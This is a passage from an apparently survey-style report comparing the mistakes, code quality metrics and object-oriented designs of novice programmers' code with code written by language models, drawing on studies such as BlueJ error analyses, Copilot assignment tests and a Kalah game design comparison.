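Many of Copilot's failures came from the wording of the tasks. When the researchers replaced "older people are at the front" with "descending order", the share of correct programs rose from 14% to 79%. In the birthday task, all 50 programs failed because Copilot wrote one function instead of the required three. When the researchers described each function separately, Copilot got 88%, 0% and 40% right. Its programs for the second function treated the second item in each birthday as the month, when the month came first. Adding one example raised the share of correct programs for that function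 to 91%. The task description did not give the order, but none of the student programs that the researchers checked got it wrong, probably because the lecturer had explained it.

The tests also did not check whether programs followed the last task's ban on Python's built-in sorting commands. Most students followed it, but all of Copilot's passing programs used those commands. If the ban were strictly enforced, Copilot's score on that task would be 0% instead of 76%.

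The students' solutions were more varied than Copilot's. For the duplicates task, Copilot produced 28 correct programs, but only two were different once the researchers ignored names and comments. A sample of student programs contained 22 correct ones, and 21 of those were different. Copilot's correct programs had a lower average cyclomatic complexity (2.8, against 3.8 for the students on the same four tasks), partly because Copilot used banned sorting commands that made its programs simpler.

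These results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 solved nearly everything on two first-year exams in 2023, so a current model would probably write too few wrong programs on tasks this small to compare repairs. The study remains useful because it compared student and model programs on the same tasks, with the same tests and repair tool, which is rare in research on mistakes.

### What novices get wrong

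Altadmri and Brown (2015), in *37 Million Compilations*, analysed a year of activity in BlueJ, a Java programming environment for beginners, by more than 250,000 users around the world. They searched the code for 18 mistakes, drawn from an earlier survey of teachers, and timed how long each one stayed in the program. These were some of the most common:

| Mistake | Times found | Median time to fix |
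|---|---|---|
| Mismatched brackets or quotation marks | 793,232 | 17 seconds |
| Calling a method with the wrong kind of input | 464,075 | 58 seconds |
| A method that can end without returning its result | 342,891 | 37 seconds |
| Writing `=` (assign) for `==` (compare) | 173,938 | 111 seconds |
| Comparing text with `==` instead of `.equals` | 121,172 | 1,000 seconds or more |

The researchers capped repair times at 1,000 seconds and gave that value to mistakes that students never fixed. All three mistakes that reached the cap produce no compiler error. Java accepts `==` between two pieces of text, but it checks whether they are the same object in memory, not whether they contain the same letters. The program compiles and may work on some inputs, so students get no sign that the comparison is wrong.

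Brown and Altadmri (2016), in *Novice Java Programming Mistakes*, extended the analysis to two years and almost 100 million compilations, and added up the time students spent on each mistake. Students made the text-comparison mistake only 15% as often as the bracket mistake, but it took up 72% as much time in total, so ranking mistakes by count alone would place it far too low.

BlueJ's records are limited for comparison with models because they include every draft that a student compiled, whereas studies of models usually look at finished answers. The records also do not show what the student was trying to write, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a student misread a task. Studies of a single exercise can identify such mistakes, as the Rainfall research did by counting programs without a guard for empty input.

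### What models get wrong

On short tasks, models rarely make syntax errors. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model from Alibaba, on 2,268 Python and Java problems and discarded only 27 programs for syntax errors. Among the other mistakes, about 30% were wrong or missing conditions, 14% were incorrect mathematics and 11% were misused library functions.

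The researchers traced 56% of the mistakes to misleading wording in the task. They checked a suspected cause by rewording the task and seeing whether the model's next program passed. For example, one task asked whether two words "have the same characters", and the model's program also compared how often each letter appeared, but the tests expected it to ignore the counts. A human reader might have made the same choice, so the label "model error" includes some mistakes caused by badly written tasks.

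Compilation errors are more common on harder problems and in stricter languages. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for 1,651 contest-style problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and the rest crashed. A model sorted the compilation failures by cause, and its labels exactly matched human labels for 81% to 91% of a sample of 600.

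The kinds of errors depended heavily on the programming language. Missing imports (lines that make a library available) accounted for 57% of compilation errors in C++ but only 8% in Java, which loads its most common library automatically. Mismatched types, such as text where the program needs a number, accounted for 43% of Java's compilation errors. Among Java crashes, 46% came from reaching outside a list or other structure, and 26% from mishandled input.

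The number of errors also varied by model. In C++, the weakest of the seven models had 2,486 compilation errors under the basic prompt, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 102, only one of which was a missing import. The study excludes the strongest models and programs that ran but gave the wrong answer, so it covers few of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues found most often.

### Which categories match

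| Mistake | Novices | Models | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of input to a method | 19% of the BlueJ mistakes | 43% of Java compilation errors | Roughly, though the category for models also covers calculations |
| Reaching outside a list | Common enough for separate studies | 46% of Java crashes | In kind, but not in frequency |
| Mismatched brackets | 33% of the BlueJ mistakes | No separate category | No |
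| Comparing text with `==` | 5% of the BlueJ mistakes | Not counted, as it causes no error message | No |
| Missing import | Not among the 18 mistakes | 8% of Java compilation errors | No |
| Misread task | Not visible in BlueJ's records | Common in Chen and colleagues' results | Only if both sides did the same task |

Even where the categories match, the percentages are calculated from different totals. The BlueJ percentages are shares of the total for 18 chosen mistakes, while those from Nogueira and colleagues are shares of all compilation errors or all crashes. Nogueira and colleagues also dropped their source's category for missing brackets and commas, so their table has no counterpart to the most common novice mistake.

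MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Students*, compared language models' mistakes with students' by asking GPT-4 to plant bugs in Java programs and classifying them by the same 18 BlueJ mistakes. With no guidance, 68.8% of the bugs fell outside the list, and only 4.8% were mismatched brackets. When the prompt described the list, 6.4% fell outside it.

Many of GPT-4's bugs that were not on the BlueJ list were off-by-one errors, such as starting a loop at the second item. Students make these errors too, so their absence from the list doesn't show that GPT-4's bugs were unlike a student's. For a second experiment, MacNeil and colleagues used an earlier analysis of off-by-one errors in more than 22,000 submissions from 900 students. Planted bugs are also weak evidence about the mistakes a model makes when asked for a correct program.

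### Cheap for whom?

Studies that measure fix size seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues found that, among 557 wrong Python programs from six models, the median program was around 100 or more edits away from a correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were wrong less often than the other models, but their wrong programs needed more edits. The Copilot study, by contrast, found that repairs were small.

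Much of the difference probably comes from which correct program the wrong one was compared with. Wang and colleagues appear to have used the exercise's reference solution in all but 17 cases, and a program can differ from that in its names and layout without being wrong. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's wrong programs with both the reference solutions and repaired versions of the same programs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.22 to 0.44 with the reference solutions and 0.72 to 0.86 with the repaired versions. Most fixes were therefore modest, although many of the mathematical mistakes needed a new approach.

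Those repairs relied on help that a student may not have. The tool in the Copilot study started from a correct solution, and Chen and colleagues' tool had access to the failed tests and could try up to 30 times. Nogueira and colleagues gave models the test results and at most two more attempts. About 80% of missing-import errors disappeared, but only 12% of the programs then passed every test. For every kind of crash, fewer than 10% did. A program with a missing import, or a quoting error like the one in the Tartu tests, is easy to repair only if nothing else is wrong with it.

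Moradi Dakhel and colleagues concluded that Copilot could be an asset to experts and a liability to novices, who might not notice its mistakes, but they did not test this on people. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, which gave 32 first-year students five tasks each. For each task, a student read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. The student then read a program written by Code Llama, an open model from Meta, and predicted its output, which could differ from that of the described function because half of the program variants were wrong.

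The students succeeded in only 32.5% of the 160 attempts. They had trouble with unfamiliar Python, and some showed automation bias, trusting the code because a machine had written it. One of the wrong programs was meant to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, but it reversed the words again at the end. Deleting one line fixes it, provided the reader notices the mistake.

The students who most need to check a model's work may be the least likely to do so. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) summarises observations that beginners who struggled with programming tended to overestimate how correct the generated code was. Coding agents can add to the problem because they repair many crashes and compilation errors before the student sees the program. The remaining mistakes are more often silent, the kind that BlueJ's users took longest to fix.

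In the study by Zi and colleagues, the students worked out the outputs by hand, whereas in a course they could have run the program. They also saw no code by other students, so the results can't show whether a model's mistakes are harder for a beginner to spot than a classmate's.

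## Measuring code quality in short programs

Researchers usually measure the quality of short programs with static analysis, which examines a program's text and structure without running it. Static analysis is fast enough to apply to millions of programs. But most of its measures depend heavily on program length, and people and models often write programs of different lengths.

### What static analysis finds in student code

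A linter checks code against a list of rules and flags each violation. Some rules cover layout and naming, and others cover likely errors. Many detect code smells, which are patterns in working code that suggest a design or maintenance problem. *A Systematic Mapping Study of Code Quality in Education* (2023) lists duplicated code, code that never runs and overly complex code as examples. Duplication is a problem because someone who corrects one copy may forget the other.

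Keuning, Heeren and Jeuring (2017), in *Code Quality Issues in Student Programs*, ran PMD, a linter for Java, on 2.6 million saved versions of about 450,000 files. The files came from BlueJ, the beginners' environment described in section 5. They date from the 2014–15 academic year, long before code models, and the researchers kept only programs that compiled. These are some of the issues they counted:

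| Issue | Share of files with it | Share of cases that later disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Variable shared by a whole class but used in one method | 8.2% | 29.3% |
| Method with a cyclomatic complexity of 10 or more | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Class with too many methods | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Duplicated stretch of at least 50 tokens | 4.7% | 16.9% |
| Needlessly complicated true-or-false expression | 3.1% | 8.9% |
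| `if` with nothing inside it | 2.0% | 49.1% |

The issues that disappeared most often were mostly signs of unfinished work, such as an empty `if`. Students rarely removed the others. The last column overstates how often students fixed issues, because the researchers could not tell whether a student had repaired the code or just deleted it.

Files from BlueJ users who had installed a code-checking tool had slightly more issues (19.7 per 1,000 lines) than files from other users (18.2). A tool can help more when it is part of an assignment. *Common Code Quality Issues of Novice Java Programmers* (Kohlbacher, Vierhauser and Groher, 2023) describes a study by Albluwi and Salter (2020) that gave 968 beginners three such tools. Only 20.3% of the issues were in the final submissions.

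Kohlbacher and colleagues' data come from 13,665 Java files that 284 first-semester students in Linz, Austria, submitted in 2019 and 2020. PMD found 14.5 rule violations per 100 lines, and 83% of them concerned code style. The most common violation was a variable name that was too short. Tutors commented on style, but students lost no marks for poor style. A model could therefore get fewer total warnings than this class largely by choosing longer variable names.

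The choice of rules also affects the total. In a trial run with 170 rules, Keuning and colleagues found that 84% of files broke a rule about marking a method's inputs as `final`, a Java keyword that beginners may not have learned. They left that rule out of the main analysis. They also left out a rule about how classes use one another, which 39% of files broke, because they often could not see why PMD had reported it.

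Some warnings come from starter code that the student didn't write. Birillo, Artser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Code Quality Issues in Pre-written Templates of Programming Tasks*, checked 415 Java tasks on an online learning platform and found that 14.7% had at least one issue in the starter code. If students have to build on that code while the model writes from scratch, the students' results will include the teacher's faults.

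### The usual measures

The simplest measure is lines of code (LOC), usually not counting blank lines and comments. It's hard to interpret on its own, because a short program may be concise or incomplete.

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a piece of code. If someone draws the code as a chart with *N* boxes joined by *E* arrows, then

CC = E − N + 2

Drawing the novice's Rainfall program from section 1 takes six boxes and seven arrows, so the program's complexity is 3. Counting decision points and adding one gives the same answer, since it has one `while` and one `if`. The measure ignores names, layout and nesting. Three `if` statements in a row score the same as three nested ones, although the nested ones are usually harder to follow.

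A complexity of 5 may be high for one task and low for another. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes an autograder that uses the teacher's solution as the reference. If a correct student program has many more paths than the teacher's, the autograder can report that the code could be simpler.

Halstead volume (V) measures how much a reader has to take in. It divides code into operators, such as `+` and `while`, and operands, such as names and numbers:

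V = N × log₂ η

Here *N* is the total number of operators and operands, and η is the number of different ones. The line `total = total + reading` has five in total and four different ones, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. The shorter `total += reading` does the same thing with a volume of about 4.8. Renaming the variables `t` and `r` doesn't change the volume, although it makes the code harder to read.

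The maintainability index (MI) combines all three measures, and a higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC

Two programs with the same cyclomatic complexity can score differently on the maintainability index because of their length. If both have a complexity of 4, a program with a Halstead volume of 200 and 12 lines scores about 102, while one with a volume of 400 and 24 lines scores about 87. Doubling both the volume and the number of lines always lowers the score by 14.8 points, as much as adding more than 60 decision points would.

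Here are the measures for the two Rainfall programs in section 1, treating each program as a single unit and leaving out the model's explanatory comment:

| Measure | Novice program | Model program |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9 | 11 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 5 |
| Halstead volume | 204 | 343 |
| Maintainability index | 107 | 101 |

The novice's program looks better on every measure, but it crashes when there are no valid readings. The model's program is longer and has more branches partly because it handles that case. Even the four-token repair from section 5 lowers the novice program's index from 107.1 to 106.2.

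A raw count of warnings also tends to rise with length. Pylint, a linter for Python, instead gives a score out of 10, which by default is

10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other warnings) / statements

One minor warning lowers the score of a nine-statement program by 1.1 points and that of a 90-statement program by 0.1 points. A long program can therefore have more warnings than a short one and still get a higher score. The formula also treats a missing description and an unused variable as equally serious.

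People often disagree about smells too. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) cites a study in which two people checked a sample of the issues that static analysis had found in generated code. Both confirmed only 62.7% of them. In *"I Know It When I See It"* (Börstler, Störrle and colleagues, 2017), a working group of computing teachers and researchers concluded that no measures of code quality are universally accepted.

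### Student code against model code

Few studies compare a class of students with a model on these measures. In the Copilot study in section 5, Copilot's correct programs had a lower average complexity than the students', partly because Copilot used banned sorting commands.

Licorish, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Generated Code*, evaluated Python programs written by GPT-4 (April 2024 version) and only one fourth-year computing student for 72 tasks, including a sine function and a Sudoku solver. GPT-4's programs had an average complexity of 5.0, compared with 3.1 for the student's. The student's Pylint scores were slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

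GPT-4's programs passed 87.3% of the tests and the student's passed 54.9%. Some of the student's programs may have been simpler because they left cases out, as the novice's Rainfall program does. The prompts may also have made GPT-4's programs more complex. The researchers' example prompt includes requests for error handling and comments that are not in the original task description, and each input check adds a decision point.

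The reported figures also need some caution, because GPT-4's complexity scores all lie between 4.5 and 5.4, a surprisingly narrow range for such different tasks. The study included only one student, so it can't separate that student's habits from those of students in general.

Averages also hide how much students differ from one another. *ParaStudent* (2025), which tests how well models can imitate students, compares the whole spread of real and generated submissions in code length, violations of Python's style guide, and the depth and width of each program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together. Because the models are trying to write like students, the paper can't show how their ordinary code differs from student code, but the same method would suit that question.

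### Other human baselines

#### Contest-site solutions

In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems with solutions that people had posted on contest and practice sites. They generated solutions with GPT-4o in three ways and checked both the human and generated code with SonarQube, a static analysis tool that sorts issues into bugs and smells.

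The table gives each group's share of all issues found at each level. "GPT-4o" here means programs written from the problem statement alone. The other two sets of generated programs account for the rest of each total.

| Problem level | Bugs: human | Bugs: GPT-4o | Smells: human | Smells: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 89% | 8% | 22% | 51% |
| Interview | 83% | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Competition | 95% | 1% | 40% | 32% |

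On introductory problems, GPT-4o's programs had about 2.3 times as many code smells as the human-written ones. Santa Molison and colleagues report that the odds of a smell were 3.57 times as high, but they appear to have calculated this from the shares in the table, which exaggerates the gap.

The results for bugs are even harder to interpret. The researchers ran 15 solutions from each set, and all the human ones passed their tests, but only eight of GPT-4o's did. Yet the human code accounted for at least 83% of the bugs SonarQube reported at every level. SonarQube counts patterns that often cause failures as bugs, so a program can contain one and still give the right output.

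GPT-4o passed 13 of 15 with a different prompt, but that prompt included human solutions to the same problem. Another version, trained further on 240 of the problems, had the fewest code smells at every level but passed only 7 of 15.

#### Textbook and Stack Overflow answers

Paul and colleagues used a more polished baseline, comparing Java programs from four models with reference solutions by textbook authors or by programmers whose answers had scored highly on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. On average, the models' programs had 63% more code smells than the reference solutions, with increases ranging from 42% for Falcon to 85% for Codex. The increase was 73% for smells in the details of the code and 21% for design smells. The overall increase was larger on more complex tasks.

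The researchers counted code smells per program without adjusting for length. This matters because an earlier study by the same group found ChatGPT's code more complex than the human solutions in the same collection. Textbook authors and Stack Overflow contributors write short examples for others to read, and users have voted for the best Stack Overflow answers, whereas most working code has not been selected this way.

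#### Open-source functions

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made the largest of these comparisons. They collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from public GitHub projects and asked three models to implement each one from its description and opening line. For Python and Java, the models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. For C, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B replaced GPT-3.5.

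Each cell gives the human average, then the average for the models:

| Language | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Decision points per 100 lines | Maintainability index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 24 / 22 | 60.6 / 68.5 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 19 / 16 | 59.8 / 66.7 |
| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 19 / 20 | 52.1 / 62.2 |

The models' functions were about half as long as the students' and had about half as many decision points. The fourth column, calculated from the published averages, shows that both groups' functions had about the same number of decision points relative to their length.

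The models' higher maintainability index is also mostly due to their shorter code. They led by 7 to 10 points on a version of the index rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and halving a function's lines and volume adds about 8.7 points on that scale. Improta and colleagues make the same argument and do not treat the lead as a sign of quality.

The researchers think the human functions are longer mainly because they handle errors, unusual inputs and settings that the models left out. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The models also saw only a short description, about 25 tokens on average for Python and Java, while the people who wrote the original functions knew the rest of the project. A student given the same description might have left out the same things.

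### Why the results conflict

| Study | Human code | Adjusted for length? | Main tools | Models' code compared with the human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licorish and colleagues | One fourth-year student | No | Radon, Pylint | More complex, similar Pylint scores |
| Santa Molison and colleagues | Contest-site solutions | No | SonarQube | Fewer bugs, more smells on easy problems |
| Paul and colleagues | Textbook and Stack Overflow answers | No | PMD and others | More smells |
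| Improta and colleagues | Open-source functions | In part | Lizard, Pylint, PMD, Clang-Tidy | Shorter, with fewer branches |

The human baselines differ at least as much as the models do. Contest programmers write code they may never look at again. One contest solution flagged by SonarQube imports a whole library without using it, which is harmless in a contest but a nuisance in a shared project. Open-source functions often contain checks that developers added over years. GPT-4's programs looked overbuilt compared with the fourth-year student's, while other models' code looked bare compared with open-source functions. These findings are compatible, especially since the prompts for GPT-4 asked for more checks.

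Leaving out failed programs can also change the result. *Beyond Functional Correctness*, introduced in section 1, found that programs that passed their tests were longer on average than those that failed. An incomplete program often has fewer branches and warnings, so a group with many failures can look tidier than it is. Counting only correct programs removes this problem but creates a smaller one, because if weak students or models solve only the easy tasks, their correct programs will be simpler. Comparing correct programs for the same tasks avoids this.

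Longer functions have more places for a warning, so adjusting for length can remove most of an apparent finding. In the human-written Java functions, Improta and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.49 between cyclomatic complexity and the number of defects that PMD reported. Adjusting for length reduced it to 0.13. With the same adjustment, the correlation between the maintainability index and the number of defects went from −0.51 to −0.01.

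A study of students can report both the total number of warnings and the number per 100 lines, because neither is enough alone. If a model solves a task in 10 lines with two warnings and a student solves it in 40 lines with four, the model has 20 warnings per 100 lines and the student has 10. The student's program looks cleaner by that measure, but it gives the teacher twice as many warnings to review.

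Studies also use different tools and rules. Improta and colleagues left out all rules on style, naming and documentation. Doing the same in Kohlbacher and colleagues' course would remove most of the students' warnings, since 83% of violations there were about style. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes similar differences among studies of complexity. Some use Halstead's measures, while others use cyclomatic complexity or cognitive complexity, a newer measure that adds more for nested code.

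### Differences between models

The results also depend on which model a researcher picks. *Beyond Functional Correctness* measured programs by 73 models on contest-style Python problems, using Pylint, Radon and SonarQube. This table covers five of the models and counts only correct solutions to hard problems:

| Model | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Comment lines | Pylint warnings | Warnings per 100 lines |
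|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35.9 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.1 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7 | 12.9 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 41 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 127 |

DeepSeek-R1's programs had more than twice the complexity of Claude Opus 4's. If a class's correct solutions had an average complexity of 10, they would look simpler than DeepSeek-R1's programs but more complex than Claude's. Claude's programs had the second-fewest warnings in total but the second-most per 100 lines, partly because they were the shortest. The comparison between models is not exact because each solved a different set of the hard problems.

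Pylint gave Nemotron's programs more than one warning per line, most of them in its category for questionable code rather than style. So many warnings probably come from one habit that Pylint flags on almost every line, such as unusual indentation. If so, an automatic formatter could remove most of them without improving the code.

Comments also affect the maintainability index, because Radon adds points for them without checking whether they are useful. On easy problems, correct programs by o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same length (about 12 or 13 lines) and complexity (about 6). But o3's programs scored 82 and DeepSeek-R1's scored 65. The main visible difference is that o3 wrote between three and four lines of comments per program, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost none.

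All of these models have newer successors, and the study has no human baseline. Improta and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of their tasks, and static analysis reported defects in about two thirds of its answers. They had picked those tasks because earlier code written for them had many issues, so the figure is weak evidence about typical work.

### What improves a model's code

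Asking a model for clean code does not reliably produce it. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and then tested ten of the techniques on four models. With a single request, instructions about quality increased maintainability warnings for every model and barely changed complexity or the ratings by models acting as judges.

Another approach is to run a linter on the program, send its warnings back to the model and ask for a revision. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) does this with Pylint and the security checker Bandit, and reports large improvements. Kadam's results suggest that some of the improvement in such studies comes from making more requests. Kadam gave each technique the same number of requests and compared the feedback loop with asking for several programs and keeping the best,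 ranked by a score that includes the linter's warnings. The feedback loop did better than this selection only on the warning counts of its own linter.

A judge model rated the loop's code lower than the selected programs for all four models, and on one set of tests the loop lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.9 percentage points. Ratings from judge models are weak evidence, though. In one study that Kadam cites, models' readability scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for Java and only 0.02 for Python.

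Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with simple selection on a single model. Only one technique beat simple selection at its main goal by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse. But stronger models tended to write more maintainable and secure code.

If a model has revised its code with a linter, researchers should compare that code with work by students who could use the linter too, and judge both by a measure that does not come from the linter. Otherwise the result may mostly reflect who had the chance to remove warnings, as Albluwi and Salter's students did before they handed in their work.

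## Comparing the design of whole projects

A Java class consists of fields (the data it stores) and methods (the operations it can carry out). In a project with several classes, unlike in a single function, the programmer decides which classes to create, what each one is responsible for and which others it relies on. Measures taken function by function, such as cyclomatic complexity, can't distinguish a project that spreads its methods over eight classes from one that puts the same methods in a single class.

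*LLMs Still Can't Avoid Instanceof* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard six assignments from a second-year Java course. The course teaches students not to choose a program's behaviour by checking an object's type with the `instanceof` operator. Tests can't reveal this design flaw because the program may still give the right output, but anyone who adds a new type later has to find and update every check. The models still used such checks.

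### Measures for several classes

Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, compared student projects with model projects at the University of Auckland. Their measures include these:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Coupling | The other classes that a class depends on |
| Lack of cohesion | For each field, the share of the class's methods that don't use it, averaged over the fields |
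| Share of the largest class | The percentage of the project's lines that are in its largest class |
| Smell density | Code smells per 1,000 lines |
| Concepts represented | How many of the things named in the requirements have a class of their own |

Cohesion is how well the parts of a class belong together. Suppose a class has the fields `seeds` and `playerName` and four methods, three that use only `seeds` and one that uses only `playerName`. A quarter of the methods ignore the first field and three quarters ignore the second, so the class scores the average, 0.5. Splitting it into a class for seeds and a class for names gives each the best score, 0.

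Improving one measure often worsens another. If a programmer puts a 300-line project into one class, coupling is very low because the project has no other classes to depend on, but that class holds 100% of the code. Splitting the project into six classes lowers the largest class's share and raises the total coupling. Zhang and colleagues therefore report three figures each for size, complexity and coupling: the project total, the average per class and the share in the class with the highest value.

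### The Kalah assignment

Kalah is a two-player board game. Each player has six houses, which start with four seeds each, and one store. Players take turns sowing seeds around the board, and whoever collects more seeds wins. Houses and stores are both called pits.

Students in a postgraduate course on software maintainability write the game in Java as their first assignment, due in the second or third week. They work alone. Their program has to pass 19 tests, each of which plays a complete game, and they should aim for a design that is easy to maintain.

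Zhang and colleagues took 93 passing projects from March 2021, before code models were widely available, and 57 from August 2024. The assignment and the lecturers were the same in both years. In March 2026 the researchers gave the requirements and tests to three models, with three levels of design guidance:

- **None:** follow the usual Java conventions for naming and layout.
- **Broad:** also use a clear object-oriented design that fits the requirements.
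- **Specific:** also build the classes around the concepts in the requirements, give each class one responsibility, keep methods short, and keep coupling low and cohesion high.

Each model made 90 attempts at each level. If a project failed a test, the researchers returned the code and the test output to the model and asked for a repair, up to five times. They dropped projects that still failed. The cells below give the number of passing projects out of 90 with no, broad and specific guidance:

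| Model | Passed at the first attempt | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 / 48 / 50 | 90 / 90 / 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 / 7 / 4 | 87 / 83 / 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 82 / 86 / 83 | 90 / 90 / 90 |

Adding one sentence about design to the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's first-attempt passes from 64 to 48. Asking for structure may lower pass rates in general. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which agents' test pass rates were 27 percentage points lower on average when the task came with more structural constraints. In the Kalah study, repairs made up the difference, and 795 of the 810 attempts ended in a passing project.

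Dropping the failures on both sides avoids the mismatch described in section 2, where only one side loses its weak programs. It also means the results describe what a model produces when the user keeps sending back errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had almost no projects to compare without the repairs.

The researchers also checked whether the 2024 students could have had a model write the whole project. They ran the version without design guidance 90 times each on GPT-4o from August 2024 and on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stand-in for a model that Google no longer offered. Even with five repairs, neither produced a passing project. The 2024 students must therefore have done a good part of the work, though some may have had a model write individual classes and then joined the pieces themselves.

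### How far apart the projects were

The study reports most differences as Cliff's delta, which shows how consistently the values in one group are higher than those in another. To calculate it, compare every member of the first group with every member of the second:

δ = (pairs in which the first is higher − pairs in which the first is lower) / all pairs

Suppose three model projects represent 2, 3 and 3 of the game's concepts, and three student projects represent 3, 5 and 5. Comparing each model project with each student project gives nine pairs. The model project is higher in none, lower in seven and level in two, so δ = (0 − 7) / 9 = −0.78. A delta of 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap, and 0 means that neither tends to be higher. Zhang and colleagues call a difference negligible if delta's absolute value is below 0.147, small below 0.33, medium below 0.474 and large otherwise.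 Delta depends only on which value in each pair is higher, so a tiny but consistent difference can produce a large delta.

To count concepts, the researchers picked out six things in the requirements that have their own data and behaviour: board, game, player, pit, house and store. They then read the class names in each project, accepting close synonyms. This table shows the results for the students and for the models with specific guidance:

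| | Students 2021 | Students 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts represented (median) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Projects with a board class | 82% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ... a game class | 68% | 63% | 96% | 33% | 99% |
| ... a player class | 86% | 98% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| ... a pit class | 63% | 32% | 24% | 12% | 1% |
| ... a house class | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
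| ... a store class | 70% | 51% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Largest class's share of the code (median) | 31% | 40% | 41% | 52% | 43% |

The models nearly always made classes for the board and the player but rarely for the parts of the board. Their projects were smaller than the students' and generally had fewer classes and lower total complexity and coupling. The typical GPT-5.4 project had 301 lines in six classes, and the typical Gemini 3.1 Pro project had 159 lines in four. But the models' average class was longer and more complex than the students'.

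Code from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer code smells per 1,000 lines than code from either group of students. When a model created a class for a concept, its program nearly always created the right number of objects from it, such as 12 houses per game. Students got the number wrong more often. In 2024, for example, 31% of the student projects with a house class created the wrong number of houses.

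The choice of student cohort can change the results a great deal. For the largest class's share of the code, the delta between GPT-5.4 and the students is 0.68 (large) with the 2021 cohort but 0.15 (barely above negligible) with the 2024 cohort. The delta for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 0.60 to 0.08, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro it stays large, at 0.56. A study that used only the 2024 students would therefore have found a clear difference on this measure for just one of the three models.

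The 2024 students' projects were also smaller in total than those from 2021, whereas the Auckland team projects in section 2 grew several times larger over a similar period. This is probably because the Kalah requirements are fixed, while teams with an open brief can keep adding features. Shakil and colleagues also found that more of the teams' code dealt with errors in later years.

The 2024 Kalah projects had more code smells than those from 2021, mostly inside methods, even though the models' projects generally had fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students may have edited generated code by hand and left it messier. The researchers had no record of which students used a model, so differences between the two classes or their teaching assistants could also explain the increase.

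### Too simple, or simple enough?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the models' small projects as oversimplified. If no class represents a house or a store, another class, usually the board or the game, has to handle both. That class grows, its methods become less related, and a reader who knows the rules of Kalah can't tell from the class names where the code implements them.

The obvious reply is that a program this small may not need more classes. Here are two invented ways to store the seeds. The first uses a single list of numbers:

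```java
int[] seeds = {4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0};
```

Positions 6 and 13, counting from 0, are the stores. The second gives each kind of pit its own class:

```java
abstract class Pit { int seeds; }
class House extends Pit { House() { seeds = 4; } }
class Store extends Pit { }
```

The list version is shorter, and sowing is a simple loop that adds 1 to each position in turn. However, a reader has to know what position 6 means. Suppose a new rule limits houses to ten seeds. In the version with a `House` class, the limit belongs in that class. In the list version, the programmer has to find every line that adds seeds and check whether the position is a store. But if one method of the board class adds all the seeds, only one line has to change, and the extra classes save little work.

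The reply only partly justifies the models' designs, because the specific prompt included an instruction to build classes around the concepts in the requirements. A shortage of classes can't explain GPT-5.4's result either, since its typical project had as many classes as there were concepts but represented only three of those concepts.

A similar pattern appears in larger projects. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models develop existing Python projects over many rounds and compared the models' successful solutions with the developers' own. All 20 models changed fewer lines than the developers and scored lower on the maintainability index, although 15 scored higher on Pylint. The researchers think the developers' extra lines went into better structure, but did not check what those lines did.

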